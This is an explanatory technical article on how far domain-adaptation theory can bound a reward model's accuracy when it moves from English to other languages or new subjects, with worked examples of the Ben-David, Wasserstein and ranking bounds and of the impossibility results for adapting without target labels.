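# Generalization bounds for reward models under language and domain shift

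## What does it mean for a reward model to be accurate in another language?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the answers of a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers use these scores to train the language model. They build and test most reward models in English (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024, *M-RewardBench*), then release the resulting chatbots to people who write in Korean, Hindi or Portuguese. Experiments can partly answer whether the scores still match people's preferences in those languages. The question also falls under domain adaptation, the branch of learning theory on how a model's error grows when the data it is used on differ from its training data.

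The usual training procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators read a prompt with two answers and mark the better one, and the developers fit a reward model to many of these choices. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to do this for InstructGPT, an early model whose training set the pattern for later ones. The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), newer methods add rewards for things a program can check, such as whether a calculation is right, but some still combine these with reward models fitted to preferences. If the reward model ranks Korean answers badly, the language model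 is trained towards bad Korean answers.

### From scores to accuracy

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that, as Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recalls, comes from the matching of players in games. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that people prefer A is then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

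If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same chance, because the formula uses only the difference. In training, the developers minimise the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the marked pairs. This term is 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on score differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

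*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's strong assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number per answer accounts for them, and it doesn't matter who the annotator is. All of these often fail in practice. The last is a particular problem across languages, since annotators in Seoul and Chicago may want different things from an answer, but the formula gives each answer only one score.

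The standard measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) count a tie as half in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* Suppose a reward model scores four pairs of Korean answers, and the answer that Korean readers prefer scores 2.0 higher in the first pair, 0.5 higher in the second, 0.3 lower in the third and the same in the fourth. The accuracy is (1 + 1 + 0 + ½) / 4, or 62.5 per cent. Guessing would average 50 per cent.

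Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores, so a lead of 0.5 counts as much as a lead of 2.0. It also would not change on Korean pairs if the model scored every Korean answer three points below its English translation, because both answers in a pair would lose the same three points. The offset would matter only when the two answers are in different languages. Such pairs occur in the multilingual part of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human preferences, where annotators had instructions to mark down answers in the wrong language.

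Reward models come in three types. A classifier reward model (Razin and colleagues call it "explicit") is a language model with a small extra component that turns its internal state into one number. An implicit reward model has no such component. Its score is β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π is the trained language model, π_ref is a reference model, usually the same model before training, and β is a fixed constant. The score measures how much more probable answer y to prompt x is under π than under π_ref. A generative reward model, also called an LLM judge, is a language model that receives the prompt, the answers and written instructions for judging, and writes a verdict. It need not produce scores, but we can still count its correct verdicts, so pairwise accuracy applies to all three types.

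### Source, target and three kinds of shift

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) provides the vocabulary for describing a change of language. It defines a domain as a distribution, which gives how often each input occurs, together with a labelling rule, which assigns each input its correct label. The source domain supplies the labelled training data, and the target domain is where the model has to work. In one of the paper's examples, a spam filter learns from the mail of many current users and then has to serve a new user whose mail looks different.

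For a reward model, the input is a prompt with two answers, and the label records which answer is preferred. The labelling rule may take values between 0 and 1. A value of 0.8 means four in five readers prefer the first answer, so even the best possible model fails to match a randomly chosen reader's preference a fifth of the time. Source error is the share of source pairs that the model ranks wrongly, which is one minus its pairwise accuracy on those pairs. Target error is the same quantity on target pairs.

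A reward model's accuracy in Korean depends on the distribution of Korean pairs it is tested on. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) tested four reward models, all trained only on English data, on 818 Korean pairs and found accuracies between 81 and 90 per cent. They then had an annotator insert a factual error into each of a set of good Korean answers, and paired each altered answer with the original. The two reward models they tried on these pairs scored 43 and 39 per cent. With only 54 pairs, neither figure is clearly worse than guessing, but both are far below 90, even though the language and training data were the same in both tests.

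Source and target can differ in several ways, and Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, sort them by means of an identity. The joint probability of an input x and a label y splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y).

In the simple cases just one of these factors changes.

Under covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while the labelling rule p(y | x) stays the same. For example, one answer to why the sky turns red at sunset might explain how air scatters light, while another attributes the colour to reflections from the sea. Translating both into Korean changes nearly every word, but the first answer is still better. A reward model trained on English may fail to prefer it, but only because the text is unfamiliar.

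If no Korean sentence occurs in the English data, it is unclear what it means for the labelling rule to "stay the same" on Korean sentences. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the older theory does not resolve this. Where source and target inputs do not overlap, the source data leave the source labelling rule undefined on target inputs, so the average difference between the two rules could be anything. The paper instead matches source inputs with nearby target inputs and compares the labels across each match. English and Korean text hardly overlap, so some matching of this kind, by translation or another method, is needed before anyone can say that the two languages share a labelling rule.

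Label shift (Kouw and Loog call it prior shift) is a change in the proportions p(y), while good and bad answers each look the same as before. Suppose a chatbot gives a good answer seven times in ten in English and four times in ten in Korean. If a developer chooses a score cut-off on English data and keeps every answer above it, a larger share of the kept answers will be bad in Korean. When answers are compared in pairs and appear in random order, the first is preferred half the time in any language, so the label proportions don't change. The inputs change instead, because more of the Korean pairs consist of two bad answers.

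Under conditional shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes. For example, a request for a short message to one's boss might get two answers, a casual draft that uses the boss's first name and a formal one. American readers might well prefer the casual draft, while Korean readers, whose language marks rank in its verb endings, might prefer the formal one. A reward model that followed the American preference would rank this pair wrongly for Korean readers, even if it understood every word of the Korean. Kouw and Loog use the term concept shift, but only for cases in which the distribution of inputs stays the same. That distribution always changes between languages, so the broader term, conditional shift, fits better here. They conclude that adapting to concept shift is impossible without labelled target data.

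Real changes of language probably combine all three. Tasche (2026) reports in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* that covariate shift and label shift are the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with, and that critics find either one alone insufficient for common adaptation tasks.

None of these definitions is specific to language, so they apply equally well to a change of subject. When a reward model moves from everyday chat to mathematics, its inputs contain many more equations (covariate shift). The share of correct answers may fall because the problems are hard (label shift). A warm, fluent answer that might have won in chat now loses to a terse, correct one (conditional shift). Razin and colleagues test both kinds of change by training reward models on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and measuring their accuracy on translated versions of its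 answers and on mathematics and programming problems.

### Representations and parallel data

In a classifier reward model, the underlying language model first turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers called the representation, which in most designs is the model's internal state at the last token. The extra component then computes the score as a weighted sum of these numbers. Razin and colleagues write this as r(x, y) = ⟨u, h⟩, where h is the representation and u is the list of weights.

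A reward model can transfer between languages if a Korean answer and its English translation have the same representation, because they then get the same score, whatever the component learned and in whichever language it learned it. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested an early reward model on summaries of English texts, then translated the material into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy fell from 72.3 per cent to 70.3 when only the prompts were translated, to 65.7 when only the answers were, and to 64.4 when both were. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues also garbled the English text by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random, and found that translation resembled light garbling, of about 15 per cent of the words, more than heavy garbling. They conjectured that the underlying model, which had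 been trained on many languages before it was trained to score, maps inputs from all of them into a shared space, but they did not test this.

In the theory, the inputs x can be either raw text or representations, and Chen and Xia treat the two alike. The choice affects how the shift is described, though. If x is a representation, the labelling rule maps representations to labels, and the size and even the kind of shift can depend on which representation is used.

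Separating the effect of language from everything else requires parallel data, meaning the same items in two or more languages. M-RewardBench is the largest example here, with versions of about 2,870 English comparisons in 23 other languages, including Korean. Son and colleagues made a smaller set from examination questions in science, mathematics and geography. Each question has one correct and one incorrect answer and appears in both Korean and English. On the easier questions, their four reward models scored between 72 and 80 per cent in Korean and between 73 and 82 per cent in English, and no model's gap exceeded five points. On a harder set of 99 questions, all four scored below 35 per cent in both languages, so they mostly ranked the wrong answer higher. For these models, moving from easy to hard questions lowered accuracy far more than moving from English to Korean.

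Parallel data are less suited to chat preferences than to exam questions, whose correct answers are the same in every language. When someone translates a chat comparison and keeps the English label, they assume that Korean readers, for example, would choose as the English-speaking annotators did, and so that there is no conditional shift. *M-RewardBench* reduces the problem by dropping some items with concepts specific to English. For the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), professionals translated 1,146 English prompts, and annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India gave their own preferences in place of copied labels.

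### Why labels are scarce outside English

The direct way to measure a reward model's accuracy in Korean is to compare it with Koreans' judgments, which are slow to collect. Son and colleagues wrote 90 instructions by hand, collected answers from 31 language models, and had fifteen people score them, with two annotators per answer spending about two and a half minutes each. This took about 200 hours of reading and produced 818 pairs, which is enough for a test. Training on a scale like InstructGPT's would take perhaps forty times as much reading, and the same amount again for each additional language. HelpSteer3-Preference required three to five annotators for every sample and drew on more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions.

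Preference data in languages other than English is scarce. *mR3* (2025), which presents a family of multilingual reward models, calls research on such models "highly limited". Its survey of training sets lists one with about 157,000 English items and another with 40,500 items across 13 languages. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,423 human-annotated pairs in 47 language varieties, an average of fewer than 140 per variety. Indonesian has over 200 million speakers, yet *IndoPref* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) describes its dataset as the first Indonesian preference dataset written entirely by people. It also notes that most multilingual sets derive from English translations. Even annotators abroad may be unrepresentative, since those who worked on the five-country dataset had to write their feedback in English, which excluded anyone who couldn't.

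Unlabelled Korean text, by contrast, costs almost nothing. A developer can collect prompts from users and generate as many answers as the computing budget allows. Ben-David and colleagues address this situation, where the source has plenty of labels and the target has few or none, and they estimate how far apart the two distributions are from unlabelled samples alone. A guarantee on target error built from such estimates would be very useful for the many languages in which nobody is going to pay for thousands of comparisons. But unlabelled text does not show which answers Korean readers prefer, so any such guarantee has to assume something about how far the source and target labelling rules agree, and that assumption has to be justified for Korean.

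## What do domain-adaptation bounds guarantee?

The best-known guarantee on target error first appeared in 2007, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues. That version assumed that source and target share one labelling rule. Ben-David and colleagues later dropped the assumption, and most work since then starts from their form. For every model h in a class H,

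ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the source and target errors of h. The class H contains every model that training could have produced, for example all reward models that share one language model and differ only in the weights of the scoring component. D is a divergence between source and target inputs, and λ is the joint error, the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single model in H achieves.

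To define D, take any two models h and h′ in the class and write ε_S(h, h′) for the share of source pairs on which their verdicts differ, and ε_T(h, h′) for the same share of target pairs. Then

D = the largest value of |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)| over all h and h′ in H.

If two reward models disagree on 20 per cent of English pairs and 28 per cent of Korean pairs, their disagreement rate changes by 0.08. If no other two models in the class show a larger change, D is 0.08. Ben-David and colleagues write D as ½d_HΔH, where HΔH is the set of possible disagreements between two models.

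Suppose a reward model ranks 15 per cent of English pairs wrongly, D is 0.08 and λ is 0.10. Its error on Korean pairs is then at most 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.33, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 67 per cent.

### The proof

The proof uses the best joint model, h*, whose source and target errors add up to λ, but it doesn't require identifying h*.

Wherever h ranks a Korean pair wrongly, either h* also ranks it wrongly or the two models disagree. Therefore

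ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).

The disagreement rate between h and h* can rise by at most D from English to Korean, because D is the largest such change for any two models:

ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + D.

Wherever h and h* disagree on an English pair, one of them is wrong:

ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Substituting each line into the one before gives ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), where the last two errors sum to λ. The argument uses the triangle inequality once in each language, with the disagreement rate as the distance between two sets of verdicts.

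### Why 67 per cent is not a forecast

A class with only two reward models, h and h*, shows how much the bound leaves undetermined. In English, h is wrong on 15 per cent of pairs and h* on a different 5 per cent, so they disagree on 20 per cent. In Korean, h* is also wrong on 5 per cent, so λ is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10.

Suppose the two models disagree on 28 per cent of Korean pairs, and h* is right on all of these, so h is wrong on them. The models then agree on the 5 per cent of pairs that h* gets wrong, so h gets those wrong too. The error of h is 28 + 5 = 33 per cent, exactly the limit.

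Suppose instead that h and h* disagree on only 12 per cent of Korean pairs, including every pair h* gets wrong. Then h is right on those 5 per cent and wrong on the other 7, so its accuracy is 93 per cent. D is still 0.08, because the disagreement rate changes by eight points in both cases, rising in the first and falling here. The same source error, divergence and λ are therefore compatible with a Korean accuracy of either 67 or 93 per cent.

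Swapping source and target in the proof gives a lower bound on the target error, ε_T(h) ≥ ε_S(h) − D − λ. With the numbers above, this bound is negative, so it doesn't rule out any possible value of the target error.

### The choice of model class

D depends on the class H because it is a maximum over pairs of models. Adding models to H adds pairs, so D can only grow or stay the same. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues describe the two extremes in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). If H contains only the two constant models, which always pick the first answer or always pick the second, the divergence is zero for any two distributions. If H contains every possible model, the divergence is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. English and Korean texts hardly overlap,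 so this distance is close to its maximum of 1, and with this H the bound guarantees nothing.

The same thing happens with a smaller model class if it contains two reward models that agree on every English pair and disagree on every Korean pair. A class of large networks that take raw text as input could well contain two such models, since the two scripts are easy to tell apart.

Enlarging the class can reduce λ, since a larger class may contain a better joint model. In the example of the message to one's boss, American readers prefer the casual version and Korean readers the formal one. A model that can detect the language could follow American taste in English and Korean taste in Korean, making few errors in either. If the class contains such a model, λ is small even though the readers' preferences conflict. But a class flexible enough to treat the languages separately probably also contains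 models that agree in English and differ widely in Korean, which makes D large.

Mohri's *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms* defines the divergence in the same way for losses other than the share of wrong verdicts. The model class has the same effect on this divergence, because the definition still takes a maximum over pairs of models.

### Which terms a developer can estimate

Source error is the easy term to estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent observations, 3,000 fresh English comparisons give its value to within about 2.5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence.

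Estimating D requires only unlabelled answer pairs from both languages. Ben-David and colleagues mix equal numbers of source and target inputs, then train a classifier to tell which domain each came from. If the best classifier has error rate e, the estimated divergence is 1 − 2e on the scale used here. An error rate of 50 per cent gives a divergence of zero, 46 per cent gives 0.08, and perfect separation gives 1.

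Computing D itself requires a classifier from the set of disagreements, which sorts inputs by whether a particular pair of models in H differ on them. Ben-David and colleagues point out that finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable even when H contains only linear models. They use an ordinary linear classifier instead, but this can only underestimate the divergence, and a valid guarantee needs an overestimate.

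Finite samples add a further term. With m′ unlabelled inputs from each domain, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ once it includes

4 √( (2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′ ),

where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. For a reward model whose scoring component has 4,096 weights, with everything else held fixed, d is 4,096. A million unlabelled pairs per language would make the extra term about 1.4, which is useless for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Getting it down to 0.05 would take about 1.1 billion pairs per language. The formula covers the worst possible distributions, so real estimates probably settle much sooner, but then the guarantee no longer comes from the theorem. Zhao and colleagues replace the VC dimension with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can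 fit random labels on the actual sample and so takes account of the data at hand.

Unlabelled text alone is not enough to compute λ, because λ includes the error of h* on Korean, and measuring that error requires labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) also lists a variant that replaces λ with the target error of the best source model plus the source error of the best target model. This variant requires target labels too.

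The 2007 paper argues that λ should be small in practice because real labelling rules tend to be "similarly simple" in both domains. This is plausible for the paper's own example, tagging nouns and verbs, but harder to argue for preferences, because readers disagree. If one reader in five dissents from the majority on every pair, in both languages, then every model is wrong at least 20 per cent of the time in each language, and λ is at least 0.40. Source error is also at least 0.20, so the guaranteed accuracy is at most 40 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Counting only the majority's choice as correct avoids this problem, but the guarantee then covers agreement with the majority, not with individual readers.

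Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would have no need to adapt a source model. A developer could use the same labels to measure accuracy directly. For a reward model that is right about 85 per cent of the time, a test the size of Son and colleagues' 818 Korean pairs gives the accuracy to within roughly 2.5 points, which is far more informative than a floor of 67 per cent. A developer with the numbers from the example but no Korean labels knows only that Korean accuracy is at least 77 per cent minus an unknown λ.

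The theory is more useful for training with a few target labels. Ben-David and colleagues also bound the error of a model trained on a weighted mix of source and target data, and find the weight that minimizes the bound. Once the number of labelled target examples exceeds roughly d/(D + λ)², the best weight on the source data is zero. With d = 4,096 and D + λ = 0.18, this threshold is about 126,000 Korean comparisons. Below it, English comparisons can still improve the bound if there are enough of them.

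### The Wasserstein form

D does not depend on how far apart inputs are. Even if every Korean representation were very close to its English counterpart, a sufficiently flexible class could still separate the two languages completely. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, use a measure that does depend on distance.

The Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the Korean representations have the same distribution as the English ones, except shifted 0.01 to the right, W₁ is 0.01, while the total variation distance may be 1.

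A small distance between representations has little effect only if the model's output changes slowly as its input moves. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance s changes its output by at most L × s. With L = 0.5, two representations 0.1 apart get outputs that differ by at most 0.05. By a classical theorem, W₁ is also the largest gap that any 1-Lipschitz function can have between its source and target averages.

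For a class of L-Lipschitz models on top of a representation, the bound, which Xian, Zhuang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning List-Level Domain-Invariant Representations for Ranking*, give in full, is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + 2L · W₁ + λ.

The proof again uses h*, and only the middle step changes. If h and h* are both L-Lipschitz, the absolute difference between their outputs is 2L-Lipschitz, so its average changes by at most 2L · W₁ between domains. With L = 0.5 and W₁ = 0.08, this term is 0.08, and the target error in the example is again at most 0.33.

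The theorem applies to models that output a probability, such as the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B, because a yes-or-no verdict jumps from 0 to 1 and so is not Lipschitz. Here ε is the error of a model that picks its verdict at random with that probability. The error bound doubles for the usual rule of choosing the higher score. Whenever that rule is wrong, the model assigned the wrong answer a probability of at least one half, so the random verdict would be wrong at least half the time. A bound of 0.33 becomes 0.66, which guarantees an accuracy of only 34 per cent.

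The value of W₁ also means little without L. Multiplying every number in the representation by ten and adjusting the model to the new scale makes W₁ ten times larger and L ten times smaller, so their product stays the same.

Shen and colleagues estimate W₁ from unlabelled data by training a second network, the critic, to give source representations high values and target representations low ones. A penalty keeps the critic's slope close to 1, and the estimate is the difference between its average values on the two domains. They chose W₁ mainly because it is easier to reduce by training. Once a domain classifier separates two languages perfectly, it gives the representation almost no gradient, while the critic still provides a useful one. But their bound still includes λ, and changing the representation can raise λ. In a counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, a representation that matches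 the two domains perfectly raises λ from 0 to 1.

### Replacing λ by the gap between labelling rules

Zhao and colleagues object that λ is usually intractable to compute and says little about why transfer fails. Their Theorem 4.1 replaces it with the distance between the source labelling rule f_S and the target labelling rule f_T:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D̃ + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| }.

E_S and E_T are averages over source and target inputs. D̃ extends D to models that output probabilities. It is the largest change between domains in how often two models' outputs differ by more than some threshold. For yes-or-no models, D̃ equals D. If English-speaking and Korean readers would choose different answers in 6 per cent of pairs, the error bound in the example is 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.29, which means accuracy of at least 71 per cent.

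The proof starts with the disagreement between h and f_T, which changes by at most D̃ from target to source, so ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h, f_T) + D̃. The triangle inequality then gives ε_S(h, f_T) ≤ ε_S(h) + E_S|f_S − f_T|. Taking the two steps in the opposite order gives the average of |f_S − f_T| over target inputs instead, and the theorem uses the smaller of the two averages.

The formula has separate terms for unfamiliar inputs and differing preferences, which λ combines. Under covariate shift, the gap between the source and target labeling rules is zero, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that a small source error and closely matched inputs are then enough for a small target error.

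This conclusion holds only if the labelling rule f_T belongs to the class. The theorem does not state this condition, but its proof relies on it when applying the definition of D̃ to h and f_T. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), by Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, gives an example in which the condition fails. 1,000 source points and 1,000 target points alternate along a line. Every source point has the label 0 and every target point the label 1. No input has two labels, so covariate shift holds. The models are thresholds, which output 1 to the left of some point and 0 to the right. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and any interval contains almost equal numbers of source and target points, so D is only 0.001. A threshold at the far left outputs 0 everywhere, so its source error is 0 and its target error is 1. Theorem 4.1 as stated would limit that target error to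 0.001. The original bound still holds, because no threshold does well in both domains and λ is 0.999.

If the labelling rules are yes-or-no and belong to the class, λ is never larger than the gap that replaces it. This is because f_T is then a candidate for the best joint model, with no target error and a source error of E_S|f_S − f_T|, and the same holds for f_S with the domains reversed. Theorem 4.1 is easier to interpret than the original bound, but in this case it is no tighter.

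Between languages, the gap also has no definite value until someone matches the inputs, as Chen and Xia point out. Matching them by translating pairs and collecting Korean readers' choices again requires Korean labels. λ requires no matching because it depends only on a single model's errors in each language.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that no method can, in general, do without target labels. For any algorithm that receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, in any amounts, there are problems with covariate shift and a small divergence on which its target error is at least one half with probability at least one half. The same is true of covariate shift with a small λ. A small divergence and a small λ together do guarantee success, even for simple training on the source data.

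The proof constructs two problems that give the algorithm identical data. For example, two groups of Korean readers might choose opposite answers in every pair. The English labels and the unlabelled Korean text are the same for both groups, so the algorithm must return the same reward model for either. That model's error rates on the two groups add up to 1, so it does no better than guessing for at least one of them. Real readers do not disagree this completely, and the theorem allows that some further fact about them could rule such cases out. The developer has to supply that fact because the data do not contain it.

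The same paper shows that using the unlabelled data can also do harm. A common method, reweighting, gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target. Consider two examples that differ only in their target labels. In both, the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the label 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and the label 1 elsewhere, and the target inputs all lie above 0.99. The best threshold on the source data outputs 0 above 0.97, with an error of 1 per cent. If the target labels are all 1, this threshold is always wrong in the target, and reweighting corrects it. If they are all 0, the threshold is always right, and reweighting makes it wrong. D is 0.99 in both examples, and λ is 0.02 in the first and 0.01 in the second, so the developer can't use these quantities to decide whether to reweight.

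Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that even under very strong further assumptions, the sample needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In the version that Ben-David presents, source and target share a labelling rule, that rule belongs to a known and very simple class, and the source covers every region of the target at no less than half the target's density. The total sample must still be at least about the square root of the number of possible inputs. There are 10⁸⁰ sequences of twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000, so the sample would have to exceed 10³⁹ examples.

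Guarantees become possible when nearby inputs nearly always have the same label. Ben-David describes one for the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each target input the label of the closest source input. This guarantee also requires covariate shift and a source that covers the target. The part of the error that depends on sample size shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/(k+1)), where m is the number of labelled source examples and k the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving that part takes 2,048 times as many examples, and reward models' representations have thousands. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) presents a more hopeful view, that well-chosen assumptions can lead to useful guarantees, while accepting that none are possible without them.

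### Newer bounds

Work from 2025 and 2026 improves parts of the bound, but the bound still depends on target labels. D takes the maximum over all pairs of models, although the proof uses only h and h*. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) uses a discrepancy that compares only the model in use with the others in its class. A maximum over fewer pairs can be smaller, but λ stays in the bound as an "irreducible constant error". *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) extends the guarantee to inputs that an attacker has altered, but assumes λ is sufficiently small.

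Other papers compare the joint distributions of inputs and labels. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) does this because a classifier can fail in the target domain even when D is low. A joint comparison accounts for differing preferences directly, but estimating it requires target labels. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026), which measures the difference with a chi-square divergence, uses the model's own predictions as the missing labels. If a reward model scores formality incorrectly in Korean, its predicted labels would contain the same error, and the estimated difference between English and Korean preferences would be too small.

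*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) bounds the error on an unseen target in terms of the errors on several labelled source domains, separate terms for changes in label proportions and in features, and the Wasserstein distance from the target to a mixture of the sources. If the target is Korean, a developer with labelled comparisons in English, French and Hindi could estimate most of these terms, but not the distance from Korean to the mixture. Since the bound contains no λ, that distance has to cover differences in labels as well as inputs, unless the developer assumes that Korean readers follow the same labelling rule as the others.

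## How do the bounds change when the model ranks pairs of answers?

Classical domain-adaptation theory is about single labelled items, such as an email marked as spam or not spam. The bounds above apply to reward models because they treat each pair of answers as one item, with the preferred answer as its label. However, a classifier reward model scores one answer at a time, and unlabelled Korean text consists of single answers. A bound that uses the distance between single Korean answers and single English ones can fail, because two datasets may contain the same answers and pair them differently.

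### Item-level and list-level alignment

Xian and colleagues studied this problem for search engines, where a model scores a list of passages by their relevance to a query. Earlier methods for adapting such a model to a new subject pooled the passages from all lists and matched the distribution of single passages in the source and target domains, which Xian and colleagues call item-level alignment. They propose list-level alignment, which matches the distributions of whole lists. Both methods train a second network, the discriminator, to tell source from target, and adjust the ranking model's representations until the discriminator fails. The discriminator receives one passage's representation at a time in item-level alignment, and all the representations from a list together in list-level alignment.

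List-level alignment implies item-level alignment, since two domains with the same lists in the same proportions also have the same items in the same proportions. The reverse is false. In an example by Xian and colleagues, the source consists of the lists (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and the target consists of (1, 3, 5) and (2, 4, 6). Each number from 1 to 6 occurs once in both domains, so the items match perfectly, but the domains have no list in common.

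A pair of answers is a list of two, so the same distinction applies to reward models. For example, half the answers in both the English and Korean data might be good, but each English pair might contain two good answers or two bad ones, while every Korean pair contains one of each.

### The bound for ranked lists

Xian and colleagues present their Theorem 4.7 as the first domain-adaptation bound for ranking. For a scoring function h on top of a representation, it has the form

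R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + 4(L_u L_y L_g + B ℓ L_h) · W₁ + λ.

R is how far the quality of the model's rankings falls below the best possible, on average. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between source and target lists of representations, and λ is again the joint error, now measured by R. ℓ is the list length, and B is the highest value the quality measure can take.

The remaining constants come from the theorem's assumptions. Sorting is discontinuous because a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can swap their ranks. The theorem therefore assumes that the model draws its ranking at random from a Plackett–Luce distribution. The model picks the top item with probability proportional to e^score, then picks each later item in the same way from those left. With only two items, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

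The quality measure may change by at most L_u for each unit of change in the true relevance scores, and the true scores by at most L_y for each unit of distance between lists. The model's scores may change by at most L_h for each unit of distance between representations. Within each domain, an L_g-Lipschitz inverse map must also recover each list from its representation.

Xian and colleagues note that the condition on true scores always holds for text, because text takes only finitely many values. The constant L_y could still be enormous, since inserting the word "not" can make a correct answer wrong while barely changing the text.

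The proof also has a gap. It writes the shortfall as the average of a function that depends on the true relevance scores, then uses the same function for source and target, even though the functions differ if the labelling rules do. Suppose both passages in every source list are relevant, so either order is perfect, but only one passage in each target list is relevant. Suppose also that the lists have identical representations in both domains, so W₁ is exactly 0. A model that puts the irrelevant target passage first has no source error. A model with the opposite order does almost perfectly in both domains, so λ is close to 0. The theorem then implies that the first model has almost no target error, although it ranks nearly every target list wrongly.

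This failure occurs only when some pairs are tied. If readers strictly prefer one answer in every pair, ranking a pair is ordinary binary classification, and the older bounds apply. The argument also works without λ if source and target share one Lipschitz labelling rule on representations.

### What list-level alignment achieved in search

Xian and colleagues tested both kinds of alignment on a ranking model with 250 million parameters. The source domain was MS MARCO, a collection of about 8 million web passages with 532,761 pairs of a search query and a relevant passage. The target domains were one collection of news articles and two biomedical collections, and the model received no relevance labels for any of them. It ranked 1,000 candidate passages for each query.

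The scores below are NDCG@10, which measures the quality of the first ten results and gives more weight to relevant passages near the top. A perfect ranking scores 1. The synthetic-query method trains on machine-written queries for the target passages and treats each passage as relevant to the query written for it.

| Target collection | No adaptation | Synthetic queries | Item-level alignment | List-level alignment |
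|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust04 (news) | 0.534 | 0.503 | 0.540 | 0.557 |
| TREC-COVID (biomedical) | 0.820 | 0.812 | 0.814 | 0.841 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 0.554 | 0.564 | 0.534 | 0.571 |

List-level alignment scored best on all three collections, about two points above the unadapted model. The gain was statistically significant on Robust04 and BioASQ but not on TREC-COVID. Item-level alignment lowered the score on both biomedical collections, and the drop was statistically significant on BioASQ.

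List-level alignment also reached its full performance with only about 100 target queries on Robust04 and TREC-COVID, although each query came with up to 1,000 passages. It needed more queries on BioASQ. These experiments changed the subject but kept the language English, and their lists had far more than two items. Still, they show that alignment can help or harm depending on whether it is applied to items or lists.

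### A bound on single answers

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, give a bound written specifically for reward models. They use it to justify a training method that makes the representations of single source and target answers hard to tell apart. Their error measure is the average, over pairs, of

σ(r(loser) − r(winner)),

where the winner is the answer that people prefer. This is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the wrong answer. It is close to 0 when the winner leads by a wide margin and 0.5 when the scores are equal.

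Their Theorem 1 states that if the reward model r is K-Lipschitz, then

ε_T(r) ≤ ε_S(r) + 2K · ¼ · W₁(answers).

The factor ¼ is the steepest slope of σ, and W₁(answers) is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of single source and target answers, each together with its prompt. The bound has no λ, so a developer could estimate the source error from English comparisons and the distance from unlabelled text, and obtain a guarantee for Korean without collecting preference labels from Korean readers.

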